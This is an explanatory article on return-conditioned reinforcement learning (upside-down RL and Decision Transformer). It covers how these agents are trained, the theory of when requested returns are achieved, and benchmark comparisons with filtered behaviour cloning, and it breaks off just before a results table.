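# Return conditioning in Decision Transformer and upside-down reinforcement learning as a way to set an agent's goal

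## How an agent is trained to take a return as a request

Return conditioning trains a decision-making program, or agent, to act on a numerical request for reward. A model learns from recorded episodes in which an earlier agent acted and collected rewards. It learns to predict each recorded action from the situation at that moment and the total reward the earlier agent went on to collect. At run time the future reward is unknown, so a user supplies that number, and the agent takes the actions the model associates with it. The two best-known versions are upside-down reinforcement learning, from 2019, and Decision Transformer, from 2021. Both use ordinary supervised learning, which fits a model to examples with known answers, instead of the usual search for the actions with the highest average reward. Whether the user's number actually controls what the agent does depends on the environment,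 the data and the size of the request.

### States, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a loop. At each time step the agent is in a state, for instance the position and speed of every joint of a simulated robot. It takes an action. The environment then produces a number, the reward, and moves to a next state, perhaps with some randomness. An episode is one run of this loop from a starting state to an end. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, or over the part of it that remains, and the reward still to come from a given step $t$ is the return-to-go:

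$$R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

An episode with rewards 2, 0 and 3 has a return of 5, and its returns-to-go at the three steps are 5, 3 and 3.

A policy gives each available action a probability in each state. Reinforcement learning usually seeks a policy with the highest possible average return by letting the agent try actions. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent instead learns from a fixed log of episodes and, as Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, cannot change the choices that produced it. The policy or mixture of policies that produced the log is called the behaviour policy.

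Many standard methods use a value function, which estimates the average return that follows a state, or a state and an action, under some policy. The agent can then compare its available actions and choose the one with the highest estimate. A return-conditioned policy instead takes a state and a return as input and outputs probabilities for actions. *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) calls its version a behaviour function and describes it as a value function with the roles of actions and returns swapped. The paper adds that the two are not exact opposites, because a value function averages over many possible futures, whereas the return given to the behaviour function in training is the total from one recorded future, including any good or bad luck in it.

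### Upside-down reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019), first drafted in December 2017, set out the idea. The agent receives commands of the form "get so much reward within so much time" and learns to obey them from its own past experience, including attempts that went badly. Srivastava and colleagues turned this into a working algorithm.

Training examples come from relabelling recorded episodes. Any segment of an episode, from step $t_1$ to step $t_2$, is a successful example of earning exactly its total reward in exactly its number of steps, whatever the agent was trying to do at the time. The total reward and number of steps become the command, and the action at $t_1$ becomes the target output. A network receives the state at $t_1$ and the command, and gradient descent trains it to give high probability to the recorded action. Because every pair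 of time steps defines a segment, one trial of 1,000 steps yields roughly half a million examples by Schmidhuber's count.

The network needs to predict only the first action of each segment, because the second action is the first action of a shorter segment. The shorter segment's command is the old desired return minus the reward just received, and the old horizon minus one step. For the same reason, the agent updates its command after every step at run time. The user issues an initial command, say a return of 200 in 300 steps. The agent samples an action from the network's output and receives a reward. It subtracts that reward from the desired return, takes one off the desired horizon and feeds the new command back into the network, repeating this until the episode ends. If the first reward is −5, the next command is a return of 205 in 299 steps.

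Srivastava and colleagues illustrate the behaviour function with an environment of four states and three actions, small enough for a complete list of commands. Action $a_1$ leads from $s_0$ to $s_1$ with a reward of 2. Action $a_2$ leads from $s_0$ to $s_2$ with a reward of 1, and the episode ends there. Action $a_3$ leads from $s_1$ to $s_3$ with a reward of −1, which also ends the episode. Episodes begin in $s_0$ or $s_1$, so only three different episodes exist, and between them they contain four different segments:

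| State | Desired return | Desired horizon | Action | Segment behind the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | 2 | 1 | $a_1$ | $s_0 \to s_1$ |
| $s_0$ | 1 | 1 | $a_2$ | $s_0 \to s_2$ |
| $s_0$ | 1 | 2 | $a_1$ | $s_0 \to s_1 \to s_3$ |
| $s_1$ | −1 | 1 | $a_3$ | $s_1 \to s_3$ |

Suppose the agent is in $s_0$ and the command is a return of 1 in two steps. The matching row gives $a_1$. The agent moves to $s_1$ and receives a reward of 2, so the command becomes a return of −1 in one step. The last row gives $a_3$, the agent receives −1, and the total is 1, as requested. If the original command had been a return of 1 in one step, the agent would have taken $a_2$.

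The return of 2 in the first row is the largest in the table, but the agent can achieve it only because the horizon stops the count after one step. If the episode continues to its end, the agent loses 1 in $s_1$ and finishes with the same total as by the other route. An action can therefore look better over a short horizon than over the whole episode.

In this example, each command happens to have a single right answer. If $a_2$ also earned 2, two segments would match the command "2 in one step", one beginning with $a_1$ and one with $a_2$, and the behaviour function would give each action a probability of one half. In general, each action's probability is the share of matching segments that began with it, even when the environment has no randomness.

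A table of this kind has no entry for a command that no segment matches, and in an environment with continuous states almost no exact matches exist. A neural network handles these cases by generalising from similar states and commands, but Srivastava and colleagues had trouble getting it to use the command reliably. When they simply joined the command to the state as one long input, results varied widely from run to run. A network can lower its prediction error considerably from the state alone, especially early in training when the recorded behaviour is not very diverse, and so give the command almost no weight. They addressed this with an architecture in which the command multiplies the features that the network computes from the state, which makes the command hard to ignore.

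The loss gives a correct prediction about a low-return segment as much credit as one about a high-return segment. Srivastava and colleagues introduce a preference for high returns through the choice of data and commands. Their agent collects its own episodes, unlike one trained offline. On Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, it began with 50 episodes of random actions and kept the best 600 episodes it had seen in a store. After each round of training, it took its 100 best episodes, set the desired horizon to their average length, and drew desired returns at random between their average return and one standard deviation above it. It then ran 20 new episodes on such commands, added them to the store, and resumed training. The desired returns keep rising as long as the agent sometimes does a little better than its previous best episodes. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that commands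 for low returns appear mainly early in training, so an agent may no longer follow them reliably at the end.

They also capped the desired return during evaluation at an estimate of the maximum. Many rewards in Lunar Lander are negative, and subtracting a negative reward raises the return still requested. Without the cap, the request in some episodes would exceed anything the agent could earn from any state.

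### Decision Transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, arrived at a similar procedure from language modelling. A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens and computes, at each position, a weighted mixture of information from the other positions. Text generators use it to predict the next word from the words before it. Chen and colleagues wrote episodes as sequences of the same sort, with three tokens for each time step:

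$$(\hat R_1, s_1, a_1, \hat R_2, s_2, a_2, \dots, \hat R_T, s_T, a_T)$$

In training, $\hat R_t$ is the return-to-go computed from the recorded episode. Decision Transformer gives the model this value instead of the individual rewards so that the model chooses actions based on future reward rather than past rewards.

The model receives the last $K$ time steps, which makes $3K$ tokens. For the simulated running robots $K$ was 20, and for most of the Atari video games it was 30. A separate linear layer for each kind of token turns it into a vector of a common size, and each vector also carries a learned code for its time step. A mask prevents any position from drawing on later ones. The model predicts action $a_t$ from its output at the position of $s_t$, where it has access to the current state, the current return-to-go and the earlier steps, but not to the answer. For continuous actions the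 loss is the squared error, averaged over the steps in the window:

$$L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t} \lVert \hat a_t - a_t \rVert^2$$

For discrete actions, the loss is cross-entropy, which penalises low probability on the recorded action. Chen and colleagues also tried having the model predict states and returns, but found no improvement and left this out. The standard version therefore does not explicitly predict the return that will follow an action.

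At run time, the first token is the return the user requests and the second is the starting state. The model outputs an action, and the environment produces a reward and a new state. The program subtracts the reward from the return-to-go, appends the result and then the new state to the sequence, and runs the model again to get the next action. Once the window is full, the program drops the oldest steps. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Chen and colleagues started with a requested return of 3,600. If the first step earned a reward of 3, the next return token would be 3,597.

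Decision Transformer introduces its method with an example of learning from poor data. The task is to reach a goal node on a graph of 20 nodes. The reward is −1 for each step until the agent reaches the goal, so the return-to-go is minus the number of steps remaining. The training data are 1,000 random walks, none of them aimed at the goal. But a walk that happens to reach the goal in three steps is still a good example of what to do when the return-to-go is −3. The model also predicts returns-to-go in this example, and the program biases those predictions towards short paths, so the user doesn't have to know the best length in advance. The generated paths came close to the shortest possible ones. In 15.8 per cent of cases, the path was not part of any recorded walk, because the model had joined pieces of several walks, which the literature calls stitching.

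Decision Transformer differs from upside-down reinforcement learning in two ways that affect later comparisons. It takes a desired return but no desired horizon, and it has a memory of several steps. That memory matters a great deal in some tasks. On the Atari game Breakout, cutting the window to a single step lowered the average score from 267.5 to 73.9, on a scale where 100 is a professional player. The Decision Transformer paper suggests that the earlier steps help the model identify which of the policies behind the data it is imitating. The paper's training sets often mix policies, and one kind combines a million steps from a mediocre policy with a million from an expert.

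### Relatives of the two methods

Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, proposed much the same idea at almost the same time as Schmidhuber. They treat a mediocre episode as ideal training data for a policy meant to match that episode's return. They derive the method from the standard problem of raising the average return without straying far from the recorded behaviour. In the solution, the model imitates the recorded behaviour for each level of return, and all of the improvement comes from shifting the requests towards higher levels.

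The return-conditioned version of Kumar and colleagues' method draws one target return at the start of an episode and holds it fixed. Srivastava and colleagues object that this does not match the training data. If every step earns 1, states late in an episode always appear in training with a small return-to-go, but at run time the network receives them with the original large target. Subtracting each reward from the target as it arrives avoids the mismatch. Kumar and colleagues got better results from a second version, which conditions on an action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than the policy's usual action in that state. This version needs a value function, which return conditioning does not.

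In *RvS* (short for reinforcement learning via supervised learning), Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) simplified the approach to find out which parts matter. Their network has two layers of 1,024 units and no memory, and the request is appended to the state. The request is the average reward per remaining time step or, in navigation and manipulation tasks, a goal state to reach. On twelve locomotion datasets, where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100, this network averaged 54.7 and Decision Transformer 57.0, so the transformer is evidently not essential on these tasks. It is less clear why appending the request worked here when it had worked so badly for Srivastava and colleagues. Emmons and colleagues find that results depend heavily on network size and regularisation (measures that keep a model from fitting noise), and suspect that earlier work had not explored these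 enough.

The model need not be a neural network. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning for More Interpretable Optimal Control* (Cardenas-Cartagena, Falzari and colleagues, 2024) used random forests, which average the outputs of many decision trees. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, the forests reached training rewards of about 150, compared with about 100 for a neural network. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a joint theoretical treatment of upside-down reinforcement learning, its goal-seeking counterpart and a version of Decision Transformer that gathers new data, and it describes all three as policies conditioned on a command.

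### Four meanings of steering

The claim that a request steers an agent's behaviour can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may not support another.

The weakest property is sensitivity, which means that a different request leads to different actions. A model may lack even this if the state and the recent history already determine the recorded action, because it can then predict that action without the return, and training gives it no reason to use the return. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) finds that several existing models hardly respond to the request on some tasks. Sensitivity also doesn't imply that the request affects how much return the agent earns. In the four-state environment, a request for 1 in one step and a request for 1 in two steps send the agent along different routes to the same total.

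A user who requests a higher return usually expects the agent to earn more reward. An agent has this property, ordering, if its average return rises with the request. Yang and Zhang make ordering an explicit constraint in training, requiring that the estimated value of the chosen action not fall as the request rises. The constraint doesn't require the return to match the request, so an agent that always earned half of what the user asked for would satisfy it.

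Calibration requires the average achieved return to equal the requested return, so a request for 50 must earn 50 on average. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (Tanaka, Abe and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a video game whose designers want a single model to provide opponents at every skill level. A player who asks for a beginner doesn't want the strongest opponent. The paper uses a stricter measure than calibration, the average absolute gap between the requested and achieved returns. An agent that earns 0 in half its episodes and 100 in the other half is perfectly calibrated for a request of 50, but its average gap is 50. In safety applications, the direction of the miss also matters. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a variant of Decision Transformer that takes one request for reward and another for a safety cost, and subtracts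 the reward earned and the cost incurred from them as the episode proceeds. An agent that incurs more cost than requested breaks the safety limit, and one that incurs much less may be needlessly cautious.

Most benchmark tables test optimality, meaning whether some request brings out the best behaviour achievable in the environment or, more modestly, the best that the data can support. The return earned doesn't have to match the return requested, so the request can be adjusted until the score is good. Emmons and colleagues tuned the request separately for each task and settled on values between 40 and 110. Chen and colleagues set it at about the highest return in the data for two of their Atari games and at about five times the highest for the other two. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), users generally start with a request above the theoretical maximum, to push the model towards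 its best behaviour.

An agent could pass that test while ignoring its request, provided that it always acted well. On the same twelve locomotion datasets, Emmons and colleagues also trained a policy that takes no request and imitates only the top tenth of episodes by return. It averaged 56.2, between the plain return-conditioned network and Decision Transformer. A good score at one high request is therefore weak evidence that the request affects the agent's behavior. A test of steering has to vary the request and record the return the agent gets each time. If the agent is calibrated over some range, it is also sensitive and correctly ordered over that range, but it is optimal only if the range extends to the best achievable return. Srivastava and colleagues measure success by how well an agent follows many different commands, and they contrast this with the traditional standard in reinforcement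 learning, the highest average return.

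## What conditioning on a return computes

With unlimited data and a network that can fit them exactly, a perfectly trained agent would choose each action with a probability equal to that action's share of the recorded moments with the same state and return-to-go, as in the four-state example. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derived this ideal policy and the conditions under which it achieves the requested return.

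### The request reweights past behaviour

Write $\beta(a|s)$ for the probability that the behaviour policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $P_\beta$ for any other probability in the episodes it produces. There are two ways to work out how often a visit to $s$ combines action $a$ with a later return of $g$:

$$P_\beta(g|s)\,P_\beta(a|s,g) = \beta(a|s)\,P_\beta(g|s,a)$$

Dividing both sides by $P_\beta(g|s)$ gives Bayes' rule, and with it the ideal return-conditioned policy:

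$$\pi(a|s,g) = \beta(a|s)\,\frac{P_\beta(g|s,a)}{P_\beta(g|s)}$$

The factor $\beta(a|s)$ is how often the behaviour policy took action $a$ in state $s$. An action it never took has probability zero whatever return the user requests. $P_\beta(g|s,a)$ is the probability of the requested return after that action, and it is the only factor through which the request can change the relative probabilities of actions. The denominator, $P_\beta(g|s)$, is the probability of that return from the state. It is the same for every action and makes the probabilities sum to one. If no episode ever earned $g$ from $s$, the denominator is zero and the formula is undefined, although a neural network will still produce an output.

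Conditioning on a return can favour an action that is less likely to earn it. Suppose the behaviour policy goes left 90 per cent of the time and right 10 per cent, and a return of 10 follows 10 per cent of the lefts and 80 per cent of the rights. Out of 100 visits, 9 go left and earn 10, and 8 go right and earn 10. An agent conditioned on a return of 10 therefore goes left with probability 9/17, or about 53 per cent, even though going right is eight times as likely to earn it. This is well below the original 90 per cent, but the agent still hasn't compared the two actions and taken the better one. In general, then, the formula doesn't support the claim in Chen and colleagues' abstract that Decision Transformer "simply outputs the optimal actions".

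The likelihood of the return, $P_\beta(g|s,a)$, also depends on what the behaviour policy did next. It is a value function for that policy that keeps the whole distribution of returns instead of only the average. If an action can lead to a high return only with a precise follow-up, and the behaviour policy usually got the follow-up wrong, the action gets little weight. A method that estimates values under the best policy would value the action assuming the best follow-up.

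One way to push harder is to raise the likelihood to a power. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, write an improved policy as

$$\pi_w(a|s) \propto \beta(a|s)\,p(o|s,a)^w$$

where $o$ is a label marking the action as a good one. Plain conditioning is the case $w = 1$. If the same exponent is applied to the return in the example above, $w = 2$ raises the probability of going right from 47 to 88 per cent, and $w = 3$ raises it to 98. Frans and colleagues train a single network to predict actions both with and without the label, and at run time they exaggerate the difference between the two predictions by a factor of $w$. Larger values gave better policies up to a point where performance broke down, and on some goal-reaching tasks the method doubled the success rate of ordinary conditioning. Ordinary conditioning had evidently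 left a good deal of improvement unused. The price of a large $w$ is that the agent moves further from the behaviour in the data, where there is less evidence about what its actions lead to.

### When the agent earns what the user requests

Brandfonbrener and colleagues' Theorem 1 limits how far the ideal agent can fall short of its request. It covers episodes of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, so returns lie between 0 and $H$. The function $f(s)$ gives the request in force when the agent is in state $s$. The theorem makes three assumptions:

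1. Return coverage: from every starting state $s_1$, the behaviour policy earns exactly the requested return with probability at least $\alpha_f$, that is, $P_\beta(g = f(s_1)\,|\,s_1) \ge \alpha_f$.
2. Near-determinism: each action in each state has one usual reward and one usual next state, and the probability of anything else is at most $\epsilon$. The starting state may still be random.
3. A consistently updated request: if the agent receives reward $r$ and moves from $s$ to $s'$, then $f(s') = f(s) - r$. Subtracting each reward as it arrives, as Decision Transformer does, satisfies this if the state keeps track of the rewards so far.

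Under these assumptions,

$$\mathbb{E}_{s_1}[f(s_1)] - J(\pi_f) \le \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_f} + 2\right)H^2$$

The left side is the average requested return over starting states minus $J(\pi_f)$, the average return the agent earns. The right side comes from counting surprises, which are steps where the environment doesn't do what it usually does. The agent's run has $H$ steps, each with a surprise probability of at most $\epsilon$, and a surprise can lower the return by at most $H$, the largest possible return. That gives $\epsilon H^2$, which the proof counts twice. The term with $1/\alpha_f$ comes from surprises in the data. Some recorded episodes earned the requested return only because of a surprise, and copying their actions will usually earn a different return. Such episodes are a small part of those that earned the requested return if that return is common, but may be most of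 them if it is rare.

With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\alpha_f = 0.1$, the bound for a ten-step task is 1.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. For a hundred-step task it is 120 on a scale from 0 to 100, which is uninformative. The theorem is therefore more useful for identifying what matters than for predicting a score. Still, Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct small problems in which the dependence on $\epsilon$ and $\alpha_f$ cannot improve by more than a constant factor. The coverage condition applies literally only when returns are discrete, because no exact return has a positive probability if rewards vary continuously.

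In a fully deterministic environment, $\epsilon$ is zero and so is the bound. The reason becomes clear on multiplying the Bayes formula over all the steps of an episode. Once an action's result is certain, the probability of the remaining return after the action equals the probability of the updated request from the next state. That quantity is the numerator at one step and the denominator at the next, so it cancels, and what remains is

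$$P_{\pi_f}(a_1,\dots,a_H|s_1) = \frac{\prod_t \beta(a_t|s_t)}{P_\beta(f(s_1)|s_1)} \quad \text{if the actions earn } f(s_1), \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The agent reproduces only the behaviour policy's episodes that earned the requested return, in their original proportions. If 5 per cent of episodes from a starting state earned 80, requesting 80 makes each of them twenty times as likely and rules out the rest, so every run earns exactly 80. The agent is perfectly calibrated in this way for every return, high or low, that the behaviour policy can earn from that state.

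A corollary is that the conditioned policy is optimal if $\epsilon = 0$, $\alpha_f > 0$ and the requested return $f(s_1)$ equals $V^*(s_1)$, the best average return achievable from $s_1$, for every starting state. If the environment is only nearly deterministic, some request still brings the agent within $\epsilon(1/\alpha_f + 3)H^2$ of the optimum. The user therefore has to know the best achievable return from each starting state in advance, and the behaviour policy must sometimes have achieved it. Conditioning finds the best episodes because the user specifies their return. Dynamic programming, which computes values by working backwards from later states to earlier ones, requires neither near-determinism nor a known target, but its guarantees rest on less intuitive assumptions about what the value network can represent.

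The cancellation works only if the state contains everything that affects what comes next, including which policy was acting if several produced the data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues fit Decision Transformer into their framework by including the whole history in the state. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) argues that past rewards give the model no useful information beyond past observations and actions when it chooses an action. Successive returns-to-go differ only by the reward just received, so if that is right, the model needs only the latest return-to-go, which serves as the request.

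A real network has limited data and fits them imperfectly. Theorem 2 of the same paper caps the average return this costs, relative to the ideal policy, at

$$\sqrt{2L}\;\frac{C_f H^2}{\alpha_f}$$

$L$ is the average mismatch, over the training distribution, between the learned policy's action probabilities and the ideal policy's. $C_f$ is the largest ratio, across states, of the ideal policy's visit frequency to the behaviour policy's. The coverage condition is stronger here because the return requested in each state must have probability at least $\alpha_f$ there, not just in the initial state. The part of the error bound that more data can remove shrinks as the inverse fourth root of the number of episodes, so halving it takes sixteen times as many episodes.

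### Conditioning on success as cautious improvement

These theorems compare the conditioned policy with the user's request or the best possible policy. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) compares it with the behaviour policy that generated the data. Success conditioning imitates the actions taken in episodes that met a yes-or-no criterion. Requesting a return of 1 is the same as success conditioning when the only reward is a 1 at the end of a successful episode.

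Let $Q(s,a)$ be the probability of success after action $a$ in state $s$ if the behaviour policy then carries on, and let $V(s)$ be the probability of success from $s$ overall. The action's advantage is $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Bayes' rule becomes

$$\pi_+(a|s) = \beta(a|s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)} = \beta(a|s)\left(1 + \frac{A(s,a)}{V(s)}\right)$$

An action that succeeds 10 per cent more often than the state's average, in relative terms, becomes 10 per cent more likely.

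Russo proves that this policy is the exact solution to a trust-region problem. Trust-region methods improve a policy using an estimate of the gain that is accurate only near the old policy, so they maximise the estimate while limiting how far the new policy may move. The estimate in this case adds up the advantages of the new policy's actions over the states that the behaviour policy visits. The distance is the chi-squared divergence,

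$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\beta) = \sum_a \beta(a|s)\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\beta(a|s)} - 1\right)^2$$

averaged with more weight on states that occur often in successful episodes. In most trust-region methods an engineer sets the limit. In success conditioning the data set it, through a quantity that Russo calls action-influence:

$$\mathcal{I}(s) = \sum_a \beta(a|s)\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{V(s)}\right)^2$$

Action-influence measures how much the probability of success varies with the behaviour policy's choice of action, relative to the average probability. It is zero if the behaviour policy always takes the same action, or if every action it takes is equally likely to succeed.

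Three quantities turn out to be equal at every state: the relative improvement, the size of the policy change and the action-influence.

$$\frac{\sum_a \pi_+(a|s)A(s,a)}{V(s)} = \chi^2(\pi_+\,\|\,\beta) = \mathcal{I}(s)$$

The proof starts from the formula for $\pi_+$, which gives $\pi_+/\beta - 1 = A/V$. Substituting this into the definition of the divergence gives the action-influence. For the improvement, substituting the formula for $\pi_+$ splits the sum into two parts. The first is the average advantage under the behaviour policy, which is zero by definition, and the second is again the action-influence. This improvement assumes that the agent changes only its action in the current state and follows the behaviour policy afterwards. If the agent uses the conditioned policy throughout, its success rate from each state rises by at least this proportion, so exact success conditioning never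 makes the agent worse.

It may also make the agent hardly any better. Russo's example is a two-armed bandit, a task in which the agent picks one of two options and the episode ends. One arm succeeds with probability 0.495 and the other with probability 0.505, and the behaviour policy picks each half the time, for an overall success rate of 0.5. The conditioned policy picks the worse arm with probability $0.5 \times 0.495/0.5 = 0.495$ and the better arm with probability 0.505. Its success rate is

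$$0.495 \times 0.495 + 0.505 \times 0.505 = 0.50005$$

Always picking the better arm would give 0.505, so conditioning closes 1 per cent of the gap. The identity holds exactly. The relative improvement is $0.00005/0.5 = 0.0001$. The probability of each arm changed by 1 per cent of its old value, so the divergence is $0.01^2 = 0.0001$. Each arm's advantage is 0.005 in size, a hundredth of the average success rate, so the action-influence is also 0.0001. The improvement is small because conditioning uses only the information that a success gives about which arm the agent pulled, and a success gives almost no such information, even when there is enough data to tell easily which arm is better.

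If the arms had succeeded 10 and 90 per cent of the time, the same step would have raised the success rate from 0.5 to 0.82. If one action in ten led to certain success and the other nine to certain failure, the action-influence would be 9 and the success rate would rise from 0.1 to 1. This last case is deterministic, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues' result also gives a perfect score there. In both analyses, conditioning helps less when chance makes the outcome weaker evidence of which action the agent took.

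The chi-squared limit especially restricts how much a new policy can favour rare actions. If the behaviour policy takes an action with a small probability $\delta$, a new policy under a fixed chi-squared limit can raise that probability only to the order of $\sqrt{\delta}$. Under a common alternative, a limit on the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, it can reach the order of $1/\log(1/\delta)$. For an action taken once in ten thousand times, these are about 0.01 and 0.11. The chi-squared limit restricts dropping actions less, so the new policy can always take the same action if the behaviour policy took it often.

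Russo points out that the identity lets an engineer detect a negligible improvement without running the new agent. If the old and new policies give nearly the same action probabilities on the successful episodes already collected, the improvement is negligible. The identity holds for exact conditioning, though, and Russo leaves open how well the check works for networks trained at scale.

Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) had already proved a similar guarantee that conditioning does no harm. In *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, they derived the same reweighting for outcomes in general, such as reaching a chosen goal, and showed that the conditioned policy does at least as well on the requested outcome as the behaviour policy. But they point out that this compares a policy that receives a request with one that doesn't. If the data came from an agent that was already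 acting on requests, pooling its episodes mixes actions meant for different goals, and the conditioned policy can do worse than that agent. In their two-task example, it does about 13 per cent worse.

The guarantee does not automatically cover requests for a particular return either. Russo preserves it by scaling returns to lie between 0 and 1 and labelling each episode a success with probability equal to its return, so an episode with a return of 0.7 has a 70 per cent chance of counting as a success. The weights on actions then depend on their average returns, and the average return cannot fall. A request for a return of exactly $g$ instead weights actions by their probability of producing $g$. A request for a low return is supposed to make the agent worse, and a request for a high return can favour an action that occasionally earns that return over one that earns more on average.

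### What the number adds to imitating the best episodes

A simpler way to use the returns in a dataset is to discard the low-return episodes and imitate the rest. Behaviour cloning imitates recorded actions without conditioning on a requested return. Chen and colleagues introduced a percentile version, which trains only on the top $X$ per cent of the data ranked by episode return, to test whether Decision Transformer was in effect doing the same thing.

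In theory, return conditioning is close to filtering, which imitates only episodes whose return reaches a cutoff. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that the ideal filtered policy follows the same Bayes formula, with "a return of exactly $g$" replaced by "a return of at least the cutoff", and satisfies a bound of the same form as Theorem 1. But filtering ranks whole episodes, while return conditioning labels each step with the reward still to come. An episode that starts badly and ends very well may miss the cutoff, but its final steps still enter Decision Transformer's training with a high return-to-go. If a filter keeps a tenth of the episodes, the policy trains only on those, while a return-conditioned network trains on all of them and may learn something about how the environment works from the poor ones. But it also has to represent behaviour at every level of return, which may take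 a larger network.

Chen and colleagues tested both on eight datasets of simulated robot control and on four Atari games, with only 1 per cent of the available game data:

| Method | Robot control (average) | Breakout | Qbert | Pong | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 56.1 | 267.5 | 15.4 | 106.1 | 2.5 |
| Cloning the top 10% | 56.7 | 28.5 | 6.6 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Cloning the top 25% | 52.7 | 73.5 | 16.0 | 13.3 | 1.1 |
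| Cloning the top 40% | 49.4 | 108.2 | 11.8 | 72.7 | 1.6 |
| Cloning everything | 39.5 | 138.9 | 17.3 | 85.2 | 2.1 |

On robot control, where data are plentiful, cloning the top tenth does as well as Decision Transformer. On the games it does very badly, and Chen and colleagues conclude that Decision Transformer gains from the episodes a filter discards. But cloning everything beats every filter on all four games, so the filters do badly there mainly because they leave too little data. Comparing the top and bottom rows is more informative, because for the games Chen and colleagues cloned the full data with the same transformer, without the return tokens. Conditioning on the return seems to help a lot on Breakout, somewhat on Pong and not at all on Qbert. Even the Breakout gap is uncertain, because the scores come from three training runs and vary by 60 to 100 points.

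Chen and colleagues also note that finding the best percentage requires trying several in the environment, which makes the filter unrealistic as an offline method. The same objection applies to the requested return, which users often tune the same way.

When the reward is simply success or failure, conditioning on success gives the same policy, in the ideal case, as cloning only the successful episodes. Chen and colleagues found nearly equal results for the two methods in their Key-to-Door task, where the agent must pick up a key in one room to earn a reward at a door two rooms later. With 10,000 episodes of random actions as training data, Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6 per cent of the time and cloning the successful episodes 95.1 per cent. Cloning every episode succeeded 1.6 per cent of the time. But in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze, Emmons and colleagues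 found that cloning the successes scored 41.4 on average, against 19.8 for Decision Transformer and 25.6 for their simpler return-conditioned network. The Bayes formula can't account for that difference, so it must come from how the networks learned or from the returns requested.

Later work has mostly favoured the filter when the goal is a single high score. *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) compared Decision Transformer with plain behaviour cloning and a leading value-based method, and recommended it for tasks with sparse rewards and low-quality data. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, repeated the sparse-reward comparison with a filter added. On nine locomotion datasets with all the reward moved to the last step, a small network that cloned the top tenth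 of episodes averaged 78.2 and Decision Transformer averaged 75.4. The filter won on seven of the nine, with about half the parameters and a third of the training time. On two robot manipulation tasks, the success rates were 0.89 for the filter and 0.86 for Decision Transformer. These gaps are small compared with the variation between runs, so the evidence supports a tie more than a win for the filter. Even with a tie, the filter's smaller size and shorter training time make it attractive. Omori and colleagues argue that with sparse rewards the return token only indicates which episodes were good.

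When Decision Transformer was trained on the filtered data alone, its average fell to 72.9 on locomotion and rose to 0.91 on manipulation. The drop on locomotion suggests that the poor episodes had helped somewhat. Low-return data therefore doesn't give a return-conditioned network a large or dependable advantage on these tasks.

All of these comparisons score one policy at one high target return, so they don't test the main thing the target adds, which is the ability to change the agent's behaviour without retraining. Filtering the data yields a single policy. A policy cloned from the top tenth of episodes, for example, can't act on a request for a return of 50, and to get different behaviour the user must choose a different slice of the data and train again. Yang and Zhang describe the ideal Decision Transformer as a family of policies $\pi_z$, one for each target return $z$, all held in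 one network. In a deterministic environment with good coverage, the Bayes formula implies that such a family exists and that each member earns its own target.

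## Whether behaviour follows requests within the range of the data

A network trained on limited data may not learn the family of policies that the theory describes. Srivastava and colleagues favoured high-return episodes in training, which could have led their agents to learn a single high-return policy and ignore the desired return. To test this, they gave a trained Lunar Lander agent a range of desired returns and averaged its return over 100 episodes for each. The correlation between requested and achieved returns was about 0.98. The agent could still get low returns when asked to, even though most episodes in the later stages of training had returns near the maximum.

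### Tests that vary the request

A correlation of 0.98 is good evidence that the achieved return rose steadily with the requested return. It is weaker evidence that the two matched, because an agent that always earned half of the requested return would have a correlation of exactly 1.

Other agents responded much less to requests. In a version of Lunar Lander that gives all of the reward at the last step, Srivastava and colleagues trained two agents that differed only in their random seed. One followed its requests closely. The other scored more than 200, enough to count as solving the task, for most of the requests they tried, and did worse only when the request was very low. A user could not have told the two apart from a high score at a high request.

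The test may explain some of these failures. An upside-down agent needs a desired horizon as well as a desired return, and it is unclear which horizon suits a low return. On Lunar Lander, Srivastava and colleagues used the horizon from the end of training for every request, which may have produced combinations of return and horizon that were rare in the training data. Some requests are also impossible to meet. In TakeCover, a game in which the agent dodges fireballs and earns a reward of 1 for every time step it survives, no agent can earn less than about 200. Higher requests made the returns more variable but did not raise their average, because the monsters appear at random and the game gets harder over time.

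Chen and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Decision Transformer, using four Atari games and four robot control tasks. They describe requested and achieved returns as highly correlated on every task and almost perfectly matched on Pong and two simulated running robots, HalfCheetah and Walker. They don't give numbers for the correlation or for how far achieved returns were from requested ones.

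Tanaka and colleagues measured the gap between requested and achieved returns. For each dataset, they took the range of returns from the bottom 5 per cent of episodes to the top 5 per cent, chose seven evenly spaced requests within it, and rescaled returns so that the lowest request was 0 and the highest 100. They trained each model three times and ran it for 100 episodes per request on the robots and 10 on the games. The table gives the average absolute gap for Decision Transformer and for their own design, Return-Aligned Decision Transformer. Each robot row is an average over four robots.

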